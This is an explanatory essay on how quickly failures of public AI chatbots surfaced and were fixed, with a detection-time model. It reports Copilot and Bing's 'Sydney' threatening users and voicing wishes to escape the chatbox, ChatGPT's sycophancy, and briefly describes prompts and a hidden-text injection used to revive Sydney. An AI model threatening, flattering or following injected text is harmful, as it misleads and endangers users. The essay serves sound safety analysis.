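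Colin Fraser, a data scientist in Vancouver, disputed the account. He had asked Copilot whether he should "end it all". Copilot first told him he had a lot to live for, but later in the same reply it suggested that perhaps he had nothing to live for and did not deserve happiness, and it finished with a devil emoji. Fraser told Davalos and Bass that "there wasn't anything particularly sneaky or tricky" about how he got this reply.

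Microsoft's description fits the SupremacyAGI prompt well enough, since nobody would send that message in ordinary use. The emoji request is harder to classify. Roach saw it as an attempt to break Copilot that a normal user shouldn't come across, while Mowshowitz thought someone could innocently ask for no emojis. A person in real danger might type Fraser's question. He was apparently testing the chatbot, but his intent has no bearing on whether the same words from someone else would have produced the same reply. Earlier messages can also influence an answer, and the Bloomberg article quotes only his question and the response.

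The disagreement matters because of the repair Microsoft described. It said it had strengthened its safety filters and helped the system "detect and block these types of prompts". Blocking prompts works when the dangerous ones are recognisable and nobody needs an answer to them. Blocking messages about compulsory worship would hardly affect users, but blocking questions about suicide would turn away the people for whom the answer matters most. For those questions, Microsoft would have to catch hostile replies before users saw them or retrain the model not to write them. Its filters may have checked replies as well as prompts, but it reported no change to the model.

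Digital Trends concluded that the underlying chatbot had not changed since 2023 and Microsoft had only added guardrails around it. Roach based this on the resemblance between the replies, which suggests the same model was running but can't establish it. One existing guardrail was certainly active, and it ended the conversation if users resisted SupremacyAGI too openly. Users on X noticed this and resisted more gently to keep the conversation going.

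### The earlier Sydney episode

The persona resembled "Sydney", which the same product had called itself a year earlier. Sydney was Microsoft's internal code name for the chatbot it added to Bing. Within about a week after the preview opened on 7 February 2023, users were publishing its argumentative, sulky and threatening replies. Willison collected several on 15 February. In one, Bing wrote "You are wasting my time and yours" to a user who disputed its claim that the year was 2022. When a journalist asked about its "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the hidden part of a personality, it wrote that it wanted to ignore the Bing team, escape the chatbox and "destroy whatever I want", Fortune (2023) reported. A Microsoft spokesperson stressed that the product was a preview.

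On 17 February 2023 Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges and made the chatbot end the conversation when users asked about its feelings. Microsoft said that very long sessions could confuse the model and lead to a tone the company had not intended. Over the following months it raised the limit to 30 exchanges.

Microsoft responded within ten days of the preview, but a user had complained publicly long before. On 23 November 2022, a user in India posted on Microsoft's own support forum that a chatbot called "Sidney" was misbehaving. Willison points out in *Notes from Bing Chat* that this was a week before the release of ChatGPT, when the Bing chatbot was still a secret trial. The user had threatened to report the chatbot, and it had replied that this was useless because nobody would listen.

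Microsoft opened the preview 76 days after that post and imposed the limits 86 days after it. If the post counts as the first public report, the response took nearly three months. Microsoft had changed the underlying model during the trials, so the user may have used a different version from the one in the preview. It is also unclear whether anyone responsible for the launch read the complaint. But the behaviour was very similar, and the post was public on the company's own site.

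### Was 2024 a recurrence?

Many users thought they were seeing a recurrence, the return of the same or a closely similar fault after a repair. The investor Justine Moore joked that Sydney had been making a comeback while everyone was distracted by Google's troubles with Gemini. The hostile replies of 2024 had the same repetitive sentences, sudden changes of mood and menacing emojis as those of 2023.

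The triggers were different, though. Sydney had turned hostile in long conversations, or when users contradicted it or asked about its rules, often without their trying to provoke it. With SupremacyAGI, Mowshowitz wrote, users had to "opt in", and the discovery might only mean that "now that we are looking we figured it out". Many language models will play a tyrant if a user prompts them to, so the persona is weak evidence that a particular old fault had returned.

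The emoji exchange and Fraser's conversation are better candidates. In the published parts of both, Copilot became hostile to the user without having been asked to play a villain. The emoji exchange also went wrong within a single reply, so a limit on conversation length could not have prevented it. Either Microsoft's 2023 diagnosis was incomplete or this was a new fault that resembled the old one.

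The Sydney persona may also have been available all along. After Microsoft limited the chatbot in February 2023, some users kept bringing Sydney back with special prompts and web pages. One of them, Cristiano Giardina, built a site with instructions in invisible text that the chatbot would read and follow. If the same tendency caused the 2024 replies, the behaviour did not strictly recur, because the earlier fix had only made it harder to trigger. In August 2024 Microsoft removed the switch for Creative mode, the setting Roach had been using when he received the threats. By some accounts, that mode still ran the model behind Sydney.

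## What do the four timelines show side by side?

The table sets out the four cases in the same terms and gives both figures where the record supports more than one.

| Case | Start of the clock | Detection latency | Response time | Action taken | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay (2016) | Public launch | About 6 hours to the 4chan screenshots, or 13 hours to Zoë Quinn's complaint | About 10 hours, or 3 hours | Withdrawal | None known of the racist tweets; a different fault during an accidental return six days later |
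| Galactica (2022) | Public launch | At most 6 hours, for a fault Meta had already disclosed | At least 41 hours | Withdrawal of the demo | None on Meta's site; downloaded copies still have the fault |
| AI Overviews (2024) | US launch, or start of the volunteer trial | 8 days, or 363 days | 1 to 8 days | Patch | Yes, 20 days after the first report, through a new query |
| Copilot (2024) | Unknown | Unknown; possibly a few days or less, possibly 385 days | At most 29 hours from the earliest precisely dated post; a month or more if an undated Reddit post came first | Patch | Unknown; the episode may itself have been a recurrence of the "Sydney" behaviour of 2023 |

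In all four cases, the company acted within hours or days of the earliest report that outsiders can date. Copilot's response time is the least certain because, according to an unsourced claim, its prompt had already been on Reddit for a month. The endpoints also differ. Tay's is when it stopped tweeting, which anyone could see, while Copilot's is when Microsoft told a news site that it had added precautions.

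The detection times are similar only if they are measured from general launch and Copilot is left out. Even then, six hours and eight days are both short, but eight days is about 30 times as long. Measured from the first trial, the detection time is 363 days for the glue answer and unknown for Tay, because Microsoft did not say when it had tested Tay with users.

### What determines how long detection takes

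A simple formula gives the average time until the first public report of a fault:

expected wait in days = 1 / (N × p × r)

Here N is the number of times people use the product each day, p is the chance that a single use shows the fault, and r is the chance that someone who sees the fault publishes it. Each use leads to a public report with probability p × r, so the first report takes an average of 1/(p × r) uses, or 1/(N × p × r) days.

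Suppose people see 100 million AI Overviews a day, one in 7 million shows a particular fault, and one in 100 people who see the fault post about it. About 14 people a day then see the fault, and one of them posts about it every 7 days on average. If only one in 10,000 posts about it, the expected wait for a post rises to about 700 days.

That difference could come entirely from how easy the fault is to recognise. If half the people who see a fault recognise it, and one in 50 of those post about it, r is one in 100. If only one in 200 recognise it, and one in 50 of those still post about it, r is one in 10,000. Private complaints don't count towards r. Google invites feedback on unsafe or inaccurate Overviews, so it may learn of a fault well before the public does.

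The values of N and r are assumptions. In the launch post, Reid expected hundreds of millions of people to have access within a week, so 100 million uses a day is plausible, but Google did not publish a figure. Nobody seems to have measured r. The value of p comes from Google's statement that it found content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries. That is a ceiling for all the violations Google found, so a single fault of this kind would be rarer. The example's 7 days is close to the 8 days the glue answer took only by coincidence, because a different guess for r would have given a very different result.

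Mistakes that break no policy are far more common. In Oumi's tests for The New York Times, which The Decoder also reported, 9% of Overviews were wrong even after Google had upgraded the underlying model. At that rate, 100 million Overviews a day would include 9 million wrong ones. When such an error goes unreported for months, it is almost certainly because r is very low.

The formula gives an average wait, and individual waits vary widely. With an average of 7 days, half of such faults would surface within 5 days, but one in 20 would take more than three weeks.

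A larger audience shortens the wait for a report but doesn't reduce the number of people who see the fault before anyone reports it. That number is 1/r on average, whatever N and p are, which gives 100 people in the first example and 10,000 in the second. More people see the fault while the company is responding. At 14 people a day, a response that takes 8 days exposes about 114 more, slightly more than saw it before the report.

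The glue fault could have been present throughout the year of trials before May 2024 without anyone reporting it, though by the same formula the odds are against it. With the values in the first example, there is an average of one public report for every 700 million uses. The Verge (2024) reported that, according to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, the company had served more than a billion queries during the trials. A billion uses would produce 1.4 reports on average, with a 24% chance of none. At two billion, the chance of none falls to 6%.

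Google's tests before the launch included samples of typical queries. Google did not say how large these samples were, but a sample of a million queries would have only a 13% chance of including even one fault this rare.

### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that each person uses the product without knowing what others have found. In practice, people copy prompts that work, which mostly affects the reports after the first. The first report can also come much sooner than the formula predicts, because the people who try hardest to provoke a fault are often the most eager to publish it. After AI Overviews launched, Google noticed new nonsensical searches that seemed aimed at getting wrong answers.

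A few people trying to break the product can greatly shorten the wait for a public report. If one in 10,000 uses is such an attempt, one in 1,000 attempts works, and people publish half of the successes, then 100 million uses a day produce 10,000 attempts, 10 successes and 5 public reports. The expected wait falls from 7 days to about 5 hours, although the other 99.99% of uses are the same as before.

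This is close to what happened with Tay. At its average rate of about 6,000 tweets an hour, Tay had posted roughly 35,000 by the time the 4chan thread opened, far fewer than the 700 million uses in the example. But the people in the thread wanted offensive replies and had an audience for them. Tay's tweets were also public, so someone who had never spoken to the chatbot could report one.

Galactica probably had far fewer users than Google, but its fault was much more common. In one of Meta's own tests, the largest version had given the wrong reference nearly two-thirds of the time. Many of the people trying the demo were scientists who asked about their own fields and could recognise a false answer. Meta had also warned them what to look for. Because errors were common and these users were likely to recognise them, only a few such users were needed to produce the first complaint.

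For the glue answer, a very large N made up for a very small p. The value of r was probably also high, because the answer was funny and mocking AI Overviews had become popular.

The formula is least useful for Copilot. An ordinary user had almost no chance of encountering SupremacyAGI until somebody wrote the message that produced it. After that, the persona appeared within a few tries, and people tried it to post the result. The wait therefore depended on when someone thought of the message, which the number of daily users does little to predict. Colin Fraser's question about suicide is different, because a person in distress could type it without meaning to test Copilot. That person might also be much less likely to publish the reply, so r could be low even though the reply was plainly wrong.

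### Why Microsoft and Meta withdrew two products and two others stayed online

*Deployment Corrections*, which O'Brien and colleagues published in September 2023, was an early framework for responding to a dangerous model already in use. It concerns catastrophic risks, which are far more serious than anything in these four cases, but its five types of correction cover most of what the companies did.

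| Type of correction | What it involves | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|
| User-based restrictions | Blocking some users, or admitting only approved ones | Microsoft made Tay's account private after the accidental return |
| Access frequency limits | Capping the number of prompts, users or applications | Microsoft capped use of its Bing chatbot at 50 exchanges a day in February 2023 |
| Capability or feature restrictions | Filtering outputs, resetting sessions or removing abilities | Microsoft strengthened Copilot's filters in 2024 and had limited the length of Bing conversations in 2023 |
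| Use case restrictions | Barring high-stakes uses, or narrowing what the model is for | Google further limited Overviews on health queries |
| Shutdown | Removing the model from the market, or in extreme cases destroying it | Microsoft withdrew Tay, and Meta withdrew the Galactica demo |

Microsoft and Meta presented the two products they withdrew as experiments. Microsoft called Tay "a machine learning project" in a statement quoted by Snopes (2016), and in its apology said it had created the chatbot for entertainment. According to The Decoder, Yann LeCun described Galactica as a demo, not a finished product. By contrast, Google calls AI Overviews a "core Google Search feature" on its help page and says users cannot turn it off, although they can choose a filter that shows only web links. Davalos and Bass reported that Microsoft was building Copilot into Windows, Office and its security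 software when the threats appeared.

These descriptions are only a rough guide, because a company has more reason to call something an experiment once it has failed. Meta's staff, for example, emphasized research more after the pause than LeCun had in his launch post.

People had also had little time to come to rely on Tay or Galactica, as O'Brien and colleagues point out. They worry that companies will become less willing to withdraw models once many other products depend on them. A shutdown can break customers' applications and send those customers to a competitor, and in some industries it could cause serious economic harm or even deaths. Partial restrictions do less damage, which is one reason the framework offers so many.

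Dependence is a good explanation for Copilot but a weaker one for AI Overviews. The framework recommends that companies prepare a fallback, such as an earlier version of the model, for customers who would otherwise lose service. Google already had a fallback in the ordinary search results below each Overview. It could have switched off every Overview and left people with the search engine they had used a few weeks earlier. It may have partly done this by quietly showing fewer Overviews, as Roytburg reported.

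Taking the feature offline was probably harder for Google strategically than practically. Platformer called the quality of AI search results "an existential issue for the company" and warned that someone else would make AI search work if Google could not. It also said Google could have launched Overviews in a few narrow categories. O'Brien and colleagues describe the general problem: a cautious company that withdraws its model puts itself at a disadvantage to less cautious competitors. Tay had been public for less than a day and was not as important to Microsoft's business.

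Companies also find it easier to patch a fault they can isolate. Google could stop showing Overviews for a particular search, and Microsoft could block messages that resembled the SupremacyAGI prompt. Meta had no such option with Galactica, because the model could invent a reference on almost any subject. Tay falls between these cases because Microsoft could presumably have disabled the "repeat after me" command quickly, but Tay had also written offensive lines of its own. The company would have had to find out why while the chatbot kept posting about 100 tweets a minute.

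All four considerations point towards withdrawal for Galactica and, with some doubt about isolation, for Tay. Most of them point towards a patch for AI Overviews and Copilot, so these cases alone cannot show which consideration mattered most. Microsoft's Bing chatbot in February 2023 provides a little more evidence. It was a preview that had been open for ten days, few people could have depended on it, and it turned hostile in response to many different messages. Microsoft might have withdrawn it for those reasons, as it had withdrawn Tay, but it shortened the conversations instead. The most obvious difference is that Microsoft was now competing with Google over AI search, so competition seems the best explanation. However, Microsoft also had a plausible partial fix, since it blamed much of the trouble on long conversations.

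### How long the repairs lasted

The withdrawals lasted better than the patches, mainly because the public could no longer use the withdrawn products and run into new failures. The only known lapse in Tay's withdrawal was its accidental return. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a formal process for authorising any return to service, with extensive testing and ideally outside reviewers, all of which an accidental return skips. Because Microsoft never deliberately released a repaired Tay, the public never found out whether the company had fixed the original fault.

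Meta's withdrawal of Galactica took effect only on its own website, because other people already had copies of the model. *Deployment Corrections* excludes openly released models because its restrictions are largely unenforceable on such copies.

O'Brien and colleagues separate containment, which limits the spread of a problem, from remediation, which fixes its cause. They warn that remediation can take a lot of experiment and testing, partly because a repair can introduce new faults. Containment is faster and easier to see from outside, so a short response time for the patched products usually measures how long containment took.

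Google disabled Overviews for specific searches by hand, and said in its post of 30 May that it was also working on updates to cover broad sets of queries, including ones it had not yet seen. "How much glue to add to pizza" was that kind of query, and it brought the glue advice back 12 days after the post. According to 9to5Google, the second repair seems to have covered similar searches as well. That looks like containment again, with a slightly wider block.

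Copilot's record is harder to interpret. Neowin took the hostile replies of 2024 as evidence that Microsoft's earlier guardrails had not been enough. If those replies came from the same tendency as Sydney's, the 2023 repair contained the problem without fixing its cause.

The waiting-time formula shows why a partial repair can look complete. Suppose a patch blocks nine-tenths of the ways to trigger the fault in the first example. Then p falls to a tenth of what it was, and the expected wait for a new report rises from 7 days to 70. The chance of a full month without any public report would be about 65%.

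Whether a recurring failure gets reported also depends on how hard people look for it. The glue answer was famous, so people went back to test it, and its return was likely to reach the press. Far fewer people seem to have kept testing variations of the SupremacyAGI message after early March 2024. The lack of later reports could mean that Microsoft's patch worked or that users lost interest in the joke.

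## Would less visible failures surface as fast?

Less visible failures would probably take longer to surface, but the four chatbot cases can't show how much longer. People remember Tay and the glue answer largely because users noticed them within days and mocked them. A fault that an auditor finds after two years is much less likely to become a famous example.

### How much four quick discoveries can establish

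Suppose half of all chatbot faults surface within days and half take a year, and the fast ones are ten times as likely to become famous. Then 10 of every 11 famous faults would be fast, and four famous cases picked at random would all be fast 68% of the time. If every fault were equally likely to become famous, that chance would be 6%. Four quick discoveries are therefore roughly what we should expect even if slow faults are as common as fast ones.

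Four cases would show little about how common slow discovery is, even if they had been drawn at random. If a share s of all failures is slow to surface, the chance that four random failures all surface quickly is (1 − s)⁴. That chance falls to 5% when s is about 0.53, so four quick discoveries are compatible, at 95% confidence, with as many as 53% of all failures being slow. Copilot's detection time is unknown, and leaving it out raises the limit to 63%. Getting the limit below 10% would take 29 random failures that all surfaced quickly.

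Incident databases cover far more than these four cases, but they also depend on someone noticing a failure. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed the 962 incidents then in the AI Incident Database and warned that sampling bias heavily affects its statistics. The number of reports per incident ranged from one to 58, and some incidents drew no public response even where Richards and colleagues would have expected controversy. Allmendinger and colleagues add that such databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. The AI Overviews glue answer might have gone unrecorded if a small company's chatbot had given it.

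### Delays in broader records

The largest collection of dates, from Allmendinger and colleagues, covers 9,001 incidents. The median gap between the start of the harm and the date in the database is 117 days, but this is an imperfect measure of how long detection took, with errors in both directions.

A database date may refer to the event itself, the first news report or some later development. If it refers to the event, the gap is close to zero however long the fault went unnoticed. When a record gave only a month or a year for the start of the harm, Allmendinger and colleagues used the first day of that period. Harm that began in 2023 may therefore be dated 1 January, which may make the gap almost a year too long.

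The gap is also measured from when the harm began, and users may have been exposed to the fault much earlier. Only 4,276 of the incidents had a recorded start date, and these dates may be easier to find for long-running harms that courts or regulators investigated. Finally, about 43% of all the incidents involved malicious actors or misuse, such as deepfake scams. In those cases, the delay has little to do with whether users can recognise a bad answer.

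The spread is more informative than the median. Gaps of five days or less are common enough that the four chatbot cases don't look like outliers, but gaps of 485 days or more are just as common.

*Evaluation Blindness*, by the independent researcher Priyanka Bajaj, deals with detection more directly but covers far fewer cases. It records how long each of 36 public incidents took to discover and whether any monitoring alert had fired.

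| Type of failure | Incidents | Silent | Median time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as servers running out of memory | 4 | 0% | 2 hours |
| Integration, such as answers based on out-of-date documents | 10 | 40% | 48 hours |
| Safety and compliance, such as invented legal citations | 13 | 62% | 72 hours |
| Model drift, such as an unannounced change in behaviour | 4 | 50% | 120 hours |
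| Evaluation, where the tests themselves are faulty | 5 | 100% | 720 hours |
| All | 36 | 53% | 72 hours |

The order makes sense because a server that runs out of memory produces error messages, while a faulty test reports that everything is fine. The times are less reliable than the order. Bajaj chose the incidents from court documents, regulatory filings, academic papers, company accounts and the press, so most had already caused serious harm, and the 720-hour (30-day) figure is based on five cases.

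Nearly all the medians are a whole number of days, which suggests that the times were estimated rather than measured. In one example, developers noticed in March 2023 that GPT-4 had changed, about 168 hours after the change began. OpenAI hadn't announced an update, so it is unclear how anyone could know when the change began. A second expert labelled 20 of the incidents by type of failure and agreed with Bajaj on all of them, but didn't check the times. Bajaj also believes that evaluation failures are substantially undercounted, because they rarely lead to a report that anyone could collect.

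*When Errors Become Narratives* draws on a much fuller record because Wei Wu, who wrote it, operated the system it describes. The system was a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs and sent summaries to its owner through messaging apps. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 failures that had a silent phase, during which every automated indicator looked normal. These phases lasted from 13 hours to 60 days.

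In the 13-hour case, the assistant had accidentally switched itself into a mode that emptied every reply, so its owner received no answers. In the 60-day case, a backup kept failing. The operating system was also blocking the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that seemed to show nothing was wrong.

In the failure most relevant to chatbots, a single malformed character caused an error, and the program stored the error message where it normally kept material for a daily digest. A language model then turned the message into a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened. Because the analysis was fluent and the assistant sent it to the owner as routine reading, the failure was harder to notice than a crash would have been.

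Wu reports that silent failures took ten to a hundred times as long to find as to repair. For Tay, finding and repairing the failure took about the same time. If a failure was silent, then, a company's repairing it quickly once it was found would do little to shorten users' exposure.

These figures come from one system with an unusually attentive owner, who set aside 30 minutes a week to read its output and found about 70% of the failures that way. Most people don't study their chatbot's answers for faults. The assistant had also been running only since early March, so the data could not include a failure that stayed silent for more than about three months. Wu acknowledges that failures still silent when the study ended are missing.

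### A fault that users liked

Anyone who spotted those failures would have wanted them fixed. A fault that users enjoy is a harder test of how quickly failures surface, because users have little reason to complain about it. One such fault is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter people and agree with them at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

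Users began posting examples almost immediately. When one mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential" (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). That New York Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. In *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality*, Nolan (2025) described a user who claimed to be both a god and a prophet, which ChatGPT called "incredibly powerful".

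| Event | Date in 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI releases an earlier update to GPT-4o | 27 March |
| OpenAI's leaders receive emails about extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT | March |
| eWeek covers complaints about flattery | by 23 April |
| OpenAI releases the April update | 24–25 April |
| Users post examples of extreme flattery | 25–27 April |
| OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledges the problem, and the company makes a first fix | late on 27 April |
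| OpenAI starts restoring the March version | 28 April |
| Altman says the rollback is complete for free users | 29 April |
| OpenAI publishes a detailed account | 2 May |

Detection took at most a day or two from the April release. OpenAI made its first fix about three days after the release began, by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. The full rollback then took about 24 hours. This response was roughly as fast as those in the four chatbot cases, even though the fault made the product more pleasant for many testers.

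### Why the update passed OpenAI's tests

When OpenAI trains a model with reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

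An invented example shows how a modest shift in weights could do this. Suppose an honest critique of a user's business plan scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal carries 80% of the weight, the critique has the higher total, 0.72 to 0.66. If its weight falls to 60%, the flattering reply does, 0.72 to 0.64. Training would then favour flattery, although nobody had asked for it and the critique still scored higher on the main signal.

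The system prompt may also have contributed. VentureBeat (2025) reported that OpenAI model designer Aidan McLaughlin wrote on 28 April that the company had launched the update with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had compared what appeared to be the prompts from before and after the rollback. OpenAI's later account focuses mostly on training, but it also mentions that the prompt change on Sunday night reduced much of the harm.

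The update looked good in OpenAI's tests before launch. The company had narrowed several candidates to a handful, which it tried on a small share of users. A version that staff called HH performed best. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in exaggerated language. OpenAI had no test for flattery that could have settled the matter, though its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI had to choose between favourable figures and the impressions of a few experts, and it went with the figures, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

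Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, staff had identified the fault by name before any outsider could have reported it, and a detection latency of a day or two would measure only how long the public took to notice.

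Kelsey Piper, a writer at Vox, suggested that the user tests were misleading because a flattering answer probably wins a side-by-side comparison, but people come to hate flattery when it is in every reply. This is plausible, and OpenAI likewise said that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. It doesn't explain everything, since the users who tried HH also came back more often. They may have needed longer to tire of the flattery, or the people who complained online may have differed from the average user.

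OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, and give more weight to hands-on impressions. In some cases it would also let volunteers try a model earlier. These changes all apply before release, and the company accepted that public use would still help reveal subtle changes in tone.

### Did users catch the flattery or only its excess?

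On an optimistic reading, the episode is good evidence that faults are noticed quickly. The fault scored well on the company's measurements and many users enjoyed it, yet public complaints forced a reversal within days. Evidently, with hundreds of millions of users, a fault can surface even if only a small minority dislike it.

Events in the preceding month, however, suggest that users quickly caught only an exaggerated form of an older problem. By 23 April, before OpenAI released HH, eWeek had reported that people had found ChatGPT too eager to please since the 27 March update. Reddit users complained, in threads with thousands of upvotes, that it was relentlessly cheerful and didn't challenge even their worst ideas. Altman also blamed "the last couple of" updates, not just the latest one.

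OpenAI's leaders also had private warnings. In March, Altman and others received a stream of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them in a way no human had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked staff to look into it. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told the Times that the emails put the new behaviour "on our radar".

The rollback did not remove this milder flattery. It restored the late-March version, which staff called GG and which was one of the updates Altman had criticised. An older version would have been less flattering, but OpenAI did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

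The excess was probably easy to see because the change in April was sudden. Users could compare ChatGPT with the version they had used a few days earlier, and Altman had announced on X that an update had improved its personality. If the same change had come in ten small steps, each version would have looked much like the one before. Without a comparison, a user has no obvious way to tell that praise for a business plan is unearned, unless the plan is clearly bad, like a soggy cereal café. Such users make r very small in the waiting-time formula, and those who enjoy the praise make it even smaller.

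The evidence favours the view that less visible failures take longer to fix, even when users notice them. Users complained in public about the milder flattery within four weeks of the March update, but an effective response came slowly. In August 2025, more than three months after eWeek's report, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which the Times described as less validating. The company had been testing other fixes in the meantime, so ChatGPT may have become somewhat less flattering before then.

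Some of the most serious effects were hidden in private conversations. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. The reporters could not establish how many of the crises would have happened anyway, or which ones a less flattering model would have prevented. During the spring, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, so the company was not searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

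When OpenAI examined a sample of conversations after releasing GPT-5, it found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people. This doesn't establish a cause either, since any group of 800 million people will include many who are unwell. But even this rough count required a deliberate search, because amusing screenshots could not have provided it.

Public feedback then started to favour the fault, and a company that relied only on complaints might have concluded that its fix was the problem. After GPT-5 arrived, some users complained that it was colder and felt they had lost a friend. In October, ChatGPT's head, Nick Turley, warned staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of raising daily use by 5% by the end of the year. Altman said that the company had reduced the serious mental health problems, and customers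 could again choose a friendlier personality.

### Flattery after the rollback

Complaints about flattery continued well after April. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from July to December 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. They searched for words related to flattery, so the collection shows how people recognised the behaviour but not how common complaints were among users in general.

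Some users noticed stock praise at the start of a reply. Others tested the chatbot by proposing ideas they knew to be bad, pretending to be a different person, asking the same question in two ways, or putting it to a rival chatbot. Most people wouldn't think to run such tests on an answer that pleased them.

The posts also show that users can misremember when a fault began. One user, in Noshin and colleagues' paraphrase, recalled the April version of GPT-4o as objective and thought that the flattery began after May. But the update that OpenAI withdrew for excessive flattery came out in April. The user may have meant the version that replaced it at the end of the month, but that version had already drawn complaints.

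Other people in the forum wanted affirmation, and those coping with trauma, poor mental health or isolation often sought it out and valued it as emotional support. Noshin and colleagues conclude that removing sycophancy entirely may be a mistake. This makes it harder to measure how quickly people detect sycophancy, because they may agree on what the chatbot did but disagree about whether it was a fault.

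Researchers can measure flattery without relying on complaints. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reviews several methods, starting with work by Perez and colleagues, who found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer. SYCON Bench, a more recent test, measures how soon a model abandons its position when a user keeps pushing. Another, ELEPHANT, measures how excessively a model supports the way users want to see themselves.

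Models have scored well above people on such support. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison by Cheng and colleagues, which used open-ended questions and posts from the Reddit forum "Am I The Asshole", where people ask strangers to judge their conduct. Models scored higher than humans on all five measures, which included comforting the user, approving of the user's behaviour and accepting the assumptions in a question. The forum's members may be blunter than a friend or a counsellor would be, so the gap on those posts could overstate how unusual the chatbots' behaviour is.

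Flattery can be much more frequent in harmful conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined real chatbot conversations with people who had gone through such spirals. The chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages, for instance by saying an idea was the sort that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". They sometimes dismissed evidence presented against a belief. These conversations had gone badly wrong, so the percentage doesn't apply to ordinary use.

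The broadest measurement comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), in which 1,500 participants made decisions in tasks drawn from a set of 30, such as investing money, forecasting the stock market or sharing money with a stranger. Participants first stated which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with a standard chatbot, some discussed it with a version told to be more sycophantic, and some used no chatbot.

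The standard chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the participant's leaning than one that opposed it. It gave 63% more supporting arguments than opposing ones, and it was more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks. To see whether this was typical, Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. The average model was about as sycophantic as the standard chatbot, and newer models were not clearly more sycophantic than older ones. An AI model did most of the scoring, but its ratings correlated strongly with those of human assistants.

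Participants also found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one, and were somewhat less willing to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already give close to the amount of validation people like best. That would explain why ChatGPT users rebelled against HH but mostly tolerated GG. It also implies that complaints will tend to keep flattery near the level users prefer, which may not be the level that serves them best.

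Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3% predicted that talking to the standard chatbot in this experiment would push participants further towards their initial leanings. Instead, it moved them away from those leanings by 0.22 standard deviations on average, and their answers became more accurate in tasks that had a correct answer. The useful information in the chatbot's replies apparently outweighed the effect of its flattery. However, the experiment's conversations were short and about well-defined decisions, whereas some of the people in the Times investigation had talked to ChatGPT for many hours a day over weeks or months.

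## Does this record support releasing AI early to find its faults?

The four cases support early release when users can recognise a fault on sight and the product can do little damage. They offer little evidence about faults that stay hidden, please users or do lasting harm. Outsiders had reported similar faults during Google's and Microsoft's limited trials, but both companies still released the products more widely, so finding a fault early did not guarantee that anyone would fix it.

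### What supporters of early release argue

The argument for early release starts from the premise that developers cannot foresee every fault. After Tay, Peter Lee wrote for Microsoft that the company could not "fully predict all possible human interactive misuses without learning from mistakes". Google made a similar point after the glue answer. Before launching AI Overviews, it had people attack the feature, tested it on samples of typical queries and ran it on a share of live searches. But Liz Reid wrote in Google's *AI Overviews* that "there's nothing quite like having millions of people using the feature".

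OpenAI gave the same reason in April 2023, soon after it released GPT-4. It said it could not foresee every way people would use or abuse its systems, so learning from real use was essential to making them safer. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, explains this more fully. The company had once pictured AGI arriving in a single jump. On that view, a developer should practice by treating current systems with more caution than their abilities seem to require. OpenAI did this in 2019 when it initially withheld its language model GPT-2.

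By 2025 it expected a continuous series of increasingly useful systems instead. Developers could then learn something about each system from the similar one before it, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Gradual releases would also give society time to adapt. Mistakes do the least harm while systems are weak, so a developer that kept its systems private until they were far more capable would face many unfamiliar faults at once, with more at stake.

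OpenAI allowed for exceptions. If a future model's risks outweighed its benefits, the company might test it only in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release tools the model had developed rather than the model itself.

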